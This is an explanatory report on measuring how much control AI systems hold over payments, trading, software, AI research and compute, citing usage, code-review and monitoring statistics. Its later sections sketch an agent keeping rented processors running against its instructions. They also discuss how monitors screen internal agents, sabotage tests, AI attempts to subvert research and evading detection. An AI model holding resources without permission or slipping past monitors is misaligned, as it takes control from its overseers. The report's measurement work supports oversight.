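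People therefore control a wallet mainly by deciding how much to put in it. If the grocer gives her agent £20, it can waste at most £20. Whether she could get the money back depends on how the agent paid. A card customer can dispute a charge, but Tech Times points out that stablecoin payments have no such process, and that US rules on electronic transfers do not address an agent that goes against its owner's instructions. A useful indicator would separate card payments from stablecoin payments and include the unspent balances that agents could use without approval, since these show how much people have delegated even in a month when the agents buy nothing.

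### Why the x402 totals disagree

Anyone can count x402 payments because they pass through public blockchains, but published totals differ widely. Tech Times reported that by late April 2026 about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million payments worth roughly $50 million. Harvey gives 176 million payments worth over $73 million. The blockchain analytics company Dune counted about 144 million payments worth $35 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from the analytics company Artemis and gives the lowest total, $15.0 million. Its total is lower because it excludes tests and wash trades, in which people pay themselves to create the appearance of business.

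| Count | Payments since launch | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, to 21 April 2026, filtered | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Dune | 144 million | $35 million | 24 cents |
| Tech Times, to late April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| Harvey | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |

The Tech Times and Harvey totals probably differ because they cover different blockchains, tokens or kinds of payment. Dune's *Agentic payments*, for example, covers x402 on three blockchains and includes some tokens that are not stablecoins. The passage of time probably doesn't explain the difference, because the extra 11 million payments would have to average about $2 each, roughly seven times the average of the first 165 million. CryptoSlate also reports that filtered monthly volume had fallen 77% from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million.

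Filtering out artificial payments changes the totals even more. According to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*, Artemis flagged about 48% of x402 payments and 81% of their value as artificial. The same article compares three estimates of 30-day volume: $24 million from the protocol's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium and less than $2 million from Artemis.

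Outsiders can't check whether Artemis's filter removes the right payments, because Artemis doesn't publish the details, which people could use to evade it. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter flagged an average of 64% of payments between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Four Pillars (2026) says this share fell from around 90% in the early days to the 20% range. If people stop faking payments, the unfiltered total can fall while real spending by agents rises.

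Even genuine payments may have little to do with agents running a business. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* finds that much of the volume in late 2025 was speculation, often consistent with people creating meme coins, tokens traded largely as a joke or a gamble. One payment contract then dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned mid-year. The protocol also works for any software, so a script that buys the same forecast every morning leaves much the same ledger entry as an agent that has compared six suppliers.

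The gap between share by count and share by value is enormous here. Bitquery counted every payment of the x402 type on five blockchains in August 2026 and found 18.3 million, worth $2.6 billion. Almost nine tenths of the value went through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Agents on two of the networks, Base and Polygon, made about 70% of the payments but moved only about $57,000. Their average payment was under half a cent, compared with about $142 for all payments, so their share by value was:

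0.70 × ($0.0044 ÷ $142) = about 0.002%

Analysts also disagree about August. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers worth $367,950 in a single week of the month. That is over six times the value Bitquery attributes to agents on Base and Polygon for the entire month, so the two must classify payments differently.

The number of payments is also a poor measure of spending, because a small share of payments carries most of the value. The analytics company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less, as wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports. But payments above $1 made up roughly 95% of the value by early 2026, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, which also relies on Chainalysis. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted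 x402 Volume at $19M* reports that around 4,000 wallets account for about 90% of filtered spending. One company can own many wallets, so far fewer than 4,000 people or companies may be behind most of that spending.

One Chainalysis figure suggests that people are delegating more deliberately. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first x402 payment 73 days after it first received money. By the third quarter of 2026, the median was 18 minutes. People seem to have moved from trying x402 with existing wallets to setting up wallets for agents.

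### How much shopping do agents complete?

Besides making small payments to other programs, agents can buy groceries, clothes and flights for people, usually by card. The obvious baseline for their US purchases is official online retail sales, which the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put at $340.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 17.1% of all retail sales. At that rate, Americans spend $19 million, the total of filtered x402 payments, in online shops about every seven minutes.

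The numerator is much harder to find. Digiday reports a forecast by the research company eMarketer that US sales completed entirely by agents will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion by 2030. Taken literally, the forecast implies that sales will grow by about 11% a year through 2028 and then multiply more than a thousandfold in two years.

Digiday seems to have presented a forecast of all online sales, to people and agents alike, as a forecast of purchases by agents alone. The four figures make sense if they are all in trillions and cover all online shopping. Growth from $1.76 trillion to $2.17 trillion over two years is 11% a year, the same as before, and four quarters at the Census Bureau's latest rate come to about $1.36 trillion, close to the forecast for 2026. The note to EMARKETER (2026) supports this reading, since it defines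 the sales as products and services ordered over the internet and describes a scenario in which the obstacles to fully automated shopping ease. An earlier EMARKETER chart, *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026), also refers to total online sales. Lamb, in *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, estimates that full adoption would make those sales nearly 12% higher in 2030 than they would otherwise be.

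No major retailer publicly reports sales that agents complete from start to finish, according to the State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce*. The larger figures in the press include purchases that AI only influenced. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by the software company Salesforce that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide during Cyber Week 2026, the shopping period around Black Friday, or 21% of the total. It also reports that only 8% of consumers in Salesforce's survey had ever let AI buy something for them. The consulting firm Bain expects agentic commerce to make up 15% to 25% of US online sales by 2030, a figure that includes purchases agents only influence.

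Data on website visits don't show how much AI systems spend. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US online shops from AI services rose 91% in a year. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI tool and doesn't say what share of visits or revenue they account for. Adobe found that these visitors were more likely to buy than others. The analytics company Quantum Metric found the opposite over the five days before Cyber Monday, when 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) compares the two findings and notes that automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than people do.

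A rough calculation suggests that agents' share of online sales is far below 8%. If those shoppers spend as much as everyone else and let an agent make one purchase in ten, agents would complete 0.8% of online sales, or about $2.7 billion a quarter in the US. If they let an agent make one purchase in a hundred, the figure would be $270 million a quarter. Nobody has published the share of purchases that these shoppers leave to agents.

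OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, its first attempt to let people buy inside ChatGPT, in March 2026, five months after announcing it. Tech Times reports that only about 12 of the millions of merchants on the shopping platform Shopify had gone live, and that OpenAI had built no system to collect sales tax. Users were happy to ask ChatGPT what to buy but did not want to pay in the chat. Because the product was unfinished, its failure is weaker evidence of distrust among users than it might seem. OpenAI later launched a ChatGPT wallet that sends purchases through retailers' own checkouts.

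The identity-software company Okta asked consumers how likely they would be to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Digiday reports that 31% said they were likely to and 67% said they were unlikely to, while 41% said they would not do it at all. Among early adopters, 62% said they would let an agent buy without review. The question was hypothetical, so the 8% in Salesforce's survey is a better guide to behaviour, though even that figure may include people who read the order carefully before the agent placed it.

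Spending totals also don't measure how good a deal the agent gets. Tech Times describes an Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, in which agents representing 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. People represented by more capable models got measurably better results. An auditor who checked only budgets would have missed this difference, because every agent kept to the same limit.

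### Trading by rules and by learning systems

Programs have been trading shares and currencies for decades. Estimates of algorithmic trading usually measure the percentage of all trading in a market in which a program chose at least some of the timing, price or size of an order. Commentators often say this is 60% to 75% for US shares, usually without explaining how anyone measured it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2010 that estimates for high-frequency trading alone, in which programs may buy and sell within fractions of a second, were typically 50% of volume or higher. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in 2020 that programs used to carry out large orders handled 10% to 20% of global spot currency trading, or $200–400 billion a day.

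Estimates of high-frequency trading can depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority published a study of such trading in 100 European stocks during a single month. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. When the study instead identified high-frequency trading by how quickly firms changed or cancelled their orders, the figure was 43%. By number of orders, the two methods gave 58% and 76%.

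These estimates are old, and they do not separate programs that follow fixed rules from systems that learn. If learning systems grew from 5% to 50% of trading by replacing older programs, the overall share of algorithmic trading would not change. A fixed-rule program might sell a share whenever its price falls 5% below its average for the past 50 days. Its designer chose the rule, and anyone who reads it can predict how the program will respond to a given price. A learning system works out its own strategy from data, and its designers may not know what that strategy is. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several trading systems learned by trial and error. The systems learned to hold back from competing and made higher profits, although they were not told to collude and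 could not communicate. Real markets are much messier, but the simulation shows how trading systems can develop a strategy that no person chose.

However, people can lose control of trading software even when it follows fixed rules. In 2012 faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody at Knight was directing its trading during that time, though no AI system gained anything.

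A better count would also record what each system is allowed to decide. If a pension fund's manager decides to buy a million shares and a learning system splits the order into small pieces, the system affects the price by a few hundredths of a percent. A system that decides which company to buy has far more discretion, but a simple measure of AI's share of trading by value would count both trades equally.

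### How analysts filter bots out of stablecoin volumes

Stablecoin transfers are an example of how automated activity can be separated from the rest. Blockchains recorded about $2.2 trillion of these transfers in April 2024. Visa and Allium estimated that only about $149 billion, or 7%, was ordinary payment activity.

The method has two main steps. The first removes double counting by keeping only the largest transfer in each transaction. For example, if someone swaps $100 of one stablecoin for another, the ledger shows two transfers of $100, but the method counts only one. The second removes accounts that are too busy to look like ordinary users, with thresholds of 1,000 transactions and $10 million over 30 days.

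The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it identifies bots by how much they transact. A trading bot that makes 900 modest transfers a month would count as an ordinary user. An agent that buys a weather forecast every half hour makes 1,440 payments in 30 days, so the filter could discard it along with the trading bots, even if it spends only $14. Leaving that agent out may be right for Visa and Allium's purpose, which was to measure how much people and businesses pay each other. Anyone measuring AI control would need to keep the discarded 93% and sort it into double counting, fixed-rule bots and agents that choose what to buy. The ledger alone can't separate the bots from the agents, because it doesn't record how the software behind an account makes its decisions.

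### Who owns the assets and who can move them

Different parties can own an asset, move it and decide how to invest it, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with payments. Legal title is the recognised right of ownership. Whoever has the keys or passwords can move the asset in practice. Discretion is the authority to choose investments without asking first.

| Arrangement | Legal title | Ability to move the assets | Discretion to invest |
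|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a stablecoin wallet | Usually the principal | The agent, and anyone else with the key | The agent, up to the balance |
| Savings with an automated adviser | The saver | The adviser and the firm that holds the assets | Software, within a plan the saver accepted |
| Pension fund that uses risk software | The fund or its trustees | The bank that holds the assets, on the fund's orders | Human managers, with advice from the software |

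AI systems cannot legally own anything, because only people and legal persons such as companies can hold property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI systems legal personhood. As long as no jurisdiction lets AI systems own property, an indicator based on legal title will show that they own 0% of the world's assets, however many they direct.

An AI system could own property and sign contracts through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that US law might allow someone to form a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. However, the model statute that many US states follow dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, and banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account.

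A more ordinary legal arrangement would avoid both obstacles. A person could keep all the shares, sign whatever the law requires and do what the AI system recommends. The business would look like any other on a company register. The owner could take back control at any time, so what matters is whether she ever would, which the register doesn't show.

Holding a wallet's key can matter more than legally owning the money in it. If an agent sends the grocer's stablecoins to a stranger, she is still legally entitled to them, but she may never find out whom to sue. She also can't rely on having a copy of the key, since the agent could move the money to a new wallet before she used it. Analysts should therefore measure the wallet balances that software can move on its own and, separately, how much of that money a person could freeze or recover. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, which isn't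 possible with ordinary cash.

### Automated advisers and AI-run funds

Automated advisers have far more discretion over money than shopping agents, but most of them use it predictably. A saver answers questions about her age, her goals and how much risk she can bear. The software assigns her a mix of funds, usually ones that track a whole market, and buys and sells to keep the proportions steady. If shares rise from 60% to 65% of her savings, it sells some shares and buys bonds.

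Wealthfront, one of the larger US robo-advisers, reported about $88 billion on its platform in July 2025, including a large amount of cash savings. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, managed about $14 trillion at the end of that year, roughly 160 times as much. The $88 billion overstates how much money AI controls, since much of the investing follows fixed rules and customers can move their money elsewhere.

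Publicly available funds in which a learning system picks the investments are much smaller. The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF, which launched in 2017 and uses a machine-learning model to choose US shares, has had assets of roughly $100 million, around a thousandth of Wealthfront's total. Hedge funds may give learning systems much more money, but they have little reason to publish how much, or how often their managers overrule the systems. A fund's name doesn't reliably show whether a learning system picks its investments, because some funds with "AI" in the name only buy shares in AI companies, chosen by people or fixed rules.

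### The trillions on BlackRock's Aladdin

Aladdin is the software that BlackRock uses to manage its own investments and sells to other institutions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that just a third of its clients had $21.6 trillion on the platform, based on public documents and information from the companies. The total must have been higher, and markets have risen a great deal since. BlackRock does not publish a directly comparable current figure.

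The $21.6 trillion is the amount of money people manage with the software's help. A pension fund might load its holdings into Aladdin, which estimates how much the fund would lose if interest rates rose or share prices fell. A manager reads the results and decides what to sell. Aladdin can then check the order against the fund's rules, help send it to the market and record the trade. People formally make the investment decisions, and much of the calculation relies on financial models that specialists designed, not on an AI system with aims of its own. BlackRock has also added Aladdin Copilot, a generative AI assistant that answers users' questions about their portfolios.

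On the loosest rule for what counts as an AI decision, the whole $21.6 trillion belongs in the numerator. On the strictest, which requires that no person reviewed the decision, almost none of it does. The control share gives a way to find a figure in between. Take a hypothetical pension fund with $100 billion on the platform:

- It buys and sells $30 billion of investments in a year.
- Warnings from the software prompt $6 billion of those trades.
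- In planted-error tests, staff catch half of the false warnings.

The control share is ($6 billion × 0.5) ÷ $30 billion, or 10% of the year's trading. That is $3 billion, equal to 3% of the fund's assets. Counting everything on the platform would have given $100 billion.

Even the 10% is incomplete, because it covers only trades that the fund made. If the software underestimated the risk of some mortgage bonds, it would give no warning and the fund would keep holding them. An examiner could test for this by planting a dangerous investment that the software rates as safe and seeing whether anybody objects. Managers at a fund that has used the same risk model for fifteen years might find it hard to challenge that rating, especially if the people they usually ask for a second opinion use Aladdin too.

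Figures for single funds also leave out the danger of shared software. Suppose 100 funds each have a control share of 10% and make mistakes independently. Their mistakes would mostly cancel out, with one fund selling what another buys. But if the mistakes all came from the same change to the same model, the funds would sell together, and the fall in prices could trigger further warnings. To measure this danger, an examiner would have to run the same test at many funds on the same day and add up the trades they proposed. At present, people at BlackRock would make any such change, so a high control share across its clients would mainly be evidence of the company's influence over markets, rather than an AI system's.

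## How much software, including AI itself, is made by AI?

A change to software that thousands of organisations share can affect all of them at once, so it matters who writes and checks it. Code also keeps running after its author has finished. If the grocer's agent orders too much milk, she wastes one delivery, but a mistake in the ordering software repeats every week until somebody finds it. AI systems now write a lot of code, including some of the action tools that agents use and the software that companies use to build new AI systems. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a possible indicator of how far AI systems could shape what everyone else relies on.

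A high share of AI-written software is, by itself, weak evidence that AI systems have control. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run, have written nearly all of those instructions for decades without taking control from people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that modern programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. But a compiler follows the programmer's code almost exactly, while an AI system asked for "a faster checkout page" has to decide which customer data to store, whose software to build on and what happens when a payment fails. Its control depends on how much the request left open and whether anyone would notice and undo a bad choice.

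### Three ways to count AI-written code

Companies can count the AI-written code in their own systems, including code that outsiders never see. They also decide what counts as AI-written, and a company that sells AI coding tools benefits from a high figure.

Outsiders can estimate how much software AI helps write by counting the labels that some AI tools add to commits, the batches in which programmers save their work. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line that names Claude as a co-author. This count misses any code that a programmer pastes in from a chatbot or writes with the label turned off. It also gives a commit that AI wrote entirely the same weight as one in which AI only corrected a comma.

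Estimates of Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code, also depend on the total used. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week, which implies a total of about 58 million public commits a week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives GitHub's total by mid-2026 as 275 million a week, and 2.6 million would be only 0.9% of that. The larger total may include private code, or the two counts may come from different months. Even a few months would make a big difference because GitHub's traffic is growing so fast.

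Researchers can also train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell AI-written code from human-written code. It can find AI-written code that has no label, but it makes mistakes in both directions:

reported AI share = (true AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of AI-written code but also labels 5% of human-written code as AI-written. If AI wrote 2% of all code, the classifier would label about 7% as AI-written. If AI wrote 60%, it would label 56%. Estimates of AI's share would therefore be too high in the early years and too low later, making growth look slower than it was.

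### AI's share of open-source Python

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python code from human-written code. For examples known to be human-written, they mainly used functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. When given a new pair of functions, one of each kind, the classifier rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

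The version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026), applies the classifier to 5 million functions in open-source GitHub projects. It covers 100,097 developers in the US and samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of five other countries, from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in the US, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The earlier version put Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%. Some AI companies block access from these two countries. Many Chinese programmers also use Gitee instead of GitHub, so the Chinese figure may be less representative than the others.

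The US share had been 5% in 2022, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*, and close to zero in 2020. Little AI-written code existed in 2020, so the near-zero figure suggests that the classifier rarely mistakes human-written code for AI-written code.

These estimates are probably far too low for late 2026. The data end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, and agents that write whole files have since become common. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, the share of developers who use AI tools every day rose from 47% in 2025 to over 70% in 2026. Updating the estimates would also require retraining the classifier, which recognises code from newer models somewhat less accurately. GitHub's 4.5% figure for Claude Code is more recent, but it covers one tool's commits in every programming language, so it can't extend the series.

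Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Yet only senior developers seemed to produce more with it. Increasing AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits among senior developers and no significant change among early-career ones. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI's code and spot its mistakes, which would mean that the people who delegate the most code are the least able to check it.

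### What Google and Anthropic count

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Chan and colleagues cite a later figure of 50% from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google reported 75% in April 2026. Headline figures like these omit the counting rules they depend on. If an engineer accepts ten lines from an AI tool and rewrites six of them, the company could attribute either ten lines or four to AI.

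Anthropic defines its measure more clearly, as the share of lines merged into its production code, which runs its products and systems. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes experimental code and scripts. The company considers 80% conservative because it sometimes fails to identify Claude's work and because ordinary programs generated some of the other lines.

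Another of Anthropic's figures is evidence that people write less than 20% of its code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers probably aren't typing more than they used to, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably automatically generated code or work by Claude that wasn't identified as such.

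AI's share of code can also rise steeply while people write as much as before. If a company's engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, the company's AI share is 80%, the same as at a company where AI has taken over four fifths of the engineers' coding.

### Lines, changes and products

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to add a search box to a website. The AI might write 400 lines of code where she would have written 150, and submit them as three changes instead of one. Output measured in lines or changes would be much higher, even though customers would get one search box either way.

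The best evidence of change over time comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%.

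A target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI probably did not cause the whole increase in output, because developers chose when to start using it and the company was changing in other ways at the same time. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller, less certain estimates. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and plenty of new code, where the gains were largest, so gains at most companies should be smaller.

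Anthropic's measures differ in the same way. Code merged per engineer rose eightfold, but the median respondent in its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is still somewhat too high.

He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes, and Anthropic's count of lines doesn't either. Counting finished products and their users would come closer. Because code that nobody runs can't control anything, an indicator of control should begin with software in use. It should also give more weight to code that does important work, since ten lines in a payment system can matter more than ten thousand in an abandoned game.

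### Who reviews the code?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the study's percentages, for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
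| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because there were also many more pull requests, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People still wrote comments on more pull requests than before, so a company that counted only its thorough reviews might think that oversight had improved.

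An approval without comment could mean that the code was good or that the reviewer barely looked at it. A planted-error test could distinguish the two, but review time can't reliably do so. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may have been studying them more carefully, or the pull requests may have waited longer in a queue. The AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

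Evidence on defects is thinner. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes as AI use grew, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Neither measure would detect security holes that nobody had noticed, and a company that examines its code less closely will notice fewer. The measures could also miss code that works today but is hard to understand, because it might not cause trouble for years.

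Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Human reviewers and other checks had missed all of these bugs, so the test supports adding AI review to human review. It provides little evidence on whether AI review could replace human review. To judge that, Anthropic would also need to know how often Claude misses bugs that human reviewers catch. When Claude reviews code it wrote, it may also overlook the same mistakes it overlooked while writing.

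### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Building an AI system involves much more than writing code. Researchers choose which experiments to run, monitor them and decide what the results mean. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of this research and development (R&D) Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for automation level). These are its main steps:

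| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution without people |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

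"Leads" here describes delegation rather than control, because a person sets the task and supervises. The rating doesn't show whether that person checks every result or almost none. The steep rise may partly reflect where the AL4 threshold is set. If a lot of work was just below it in February, a slightly better model could have moved that work past the threshold within months, without any team supervising much less than before.

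Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. A model could overrate Claude's contribution by mistake, for instance by taking an employee's enthusiastic message about an agent at face value. If the rating model changed between February and August, this could also explain some of the rise.

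Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings, and by using the same model to rate both months. Outsiders may soon be able to do this too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators would have access similar to employees'.

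People at Anthropic still choose most of the research questions, but the company has tested whether models could make some smaller choices. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For its best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind of moment they are in, so the 64% figure gives them little reason to let the model decide.

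The index appeared alongside figures on how Anthropic monitors its agents. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. The system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people see roughly one in a million or fewer.

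That might be enough if the automated systems forward the right 50. But the low rate of blocked actions, like the 3% override rate at the two bank branches, doesn't show whether the monitor catches what it should.

### Measures that would show weaker oversight

Other companies may publish figures like Anthropic's, but the figures might not be comparable. If one company reported 26% and another 40%, they could be counting different work. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could then sort their records into tasks such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". The distinction matters because an AI system that chooses the experiments has more control over the direction of research than one that only runs them.

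Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI R&D, including several that track oversight instead of output. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But AI could also widen it by producing more work than people can review, or by leaving researchers without the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

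Scores on research tests, improvements in computing efficiency, staff estimates of their own speed and the share of R&D spending that goes on computing could all rise while oversight stayed strong. These six measures would be more likely to show it weakening:

| Proposed measure | Possible sign of weaker oversight | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with agents told to sabotage research | Monitors catch a smaller share | Staged sabotage may differ from the real thing |
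| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt more AI recommendations with little change | Staff may play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Review time falls while AI output grows | Hours don't measure attention |
| Defects at each level of review | More serious defects surface after release | Weak checks find fewer defects |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Attempts become more common or more serious | A capable system might avoid detection |
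| Lists of what agents may do without approval | More significant actions need no approval | People may approve the rest without reading |

Some of these measures are more useful together. A company that gives AI a growing role in important decisions might simply be relying on a better system if defects in the AI's work are becoming rarer, but it would have a serious problem if they are becoming more common.

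Measuring defects would take the most effort, but it comes closest to showing whether review works. A company would take a random sample of AI-written changes and record who reviewed each one, what defects people found, when they found them and how serious they were. Comparing defect rates could still mislead, because reviewers tend to study risky changes more closely, so carefully reviewed code might show more defects than code that nobody read. The company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of several similar changes get a close review.

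It could also estimate how many defects everyone missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two reviewers search the same code independently. Suppose one finds 20 defects and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so her 15 are probably about half of all the defects, which makes about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of defect, as two copies of one AI model might, this estimate is too low.

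Even a company that collected all of this would not know what level of automation should worry it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive, and that Anthropic has not said what values of its own metrics would lead it to impose limits. None of Anthropic's published figures measure whether its staff understand the work. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An engineer like this could use good automated tests to reject every deliberately planted error and still be unable to repair the system without AI.

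## How much computing power and physical infrastructure do AI systems direct?

Engineers who no longer understand their agents' work can still stop the agents by cutting off their compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI systems. To do that, they have to know which machines the agents are using and be able to switch those machines off. Some AI systems also operate physical equipment, such as cooling plants, batteries and cars, and people can take over only if they still know how to run it.

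### Using compute, allocating it and holding it without permission

Suppose a drug company uses an agent to look for useful molecules. The agent's own model runs on one processor for ten hours. In that time, the agent rents another 64 processors for ten hours each and decides which molecules to simulate on them. When the job ends, it keeps eight of the 64 running for five more hours, although its instructions were to shut them all down.

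| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Compute used to run AI | 10 processor-hours |
| Compute an agent allocates | 640 processor-hours |
| Compute an agent holds without permission | 40 processor-hours |

The 10 hours measure only the processing that went into the agent's decisions. A company could fill a data centre with chatbots that answer homework questions, and none of them would direct any computing power. The 640 hours measure delegation, because the agent chose how to use them within a limit that somebody had set. The 40 hours would worry a safety officer most, because nobody had delegated them and the company could stop the agent from using them only if somebody noticed.

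Compute used to run AI is by far the easiest of these to estimate, so it dominates public discussion. Agents could allocate more compute than this, since they can also rent ordinary processors for work that involves no AI.

### How much compute runs AI?

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the conversion compares how many simple operations each chip can perform at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

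By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if buyers took three months to install them, or about 12 million if they took six. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five large US developers.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
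|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

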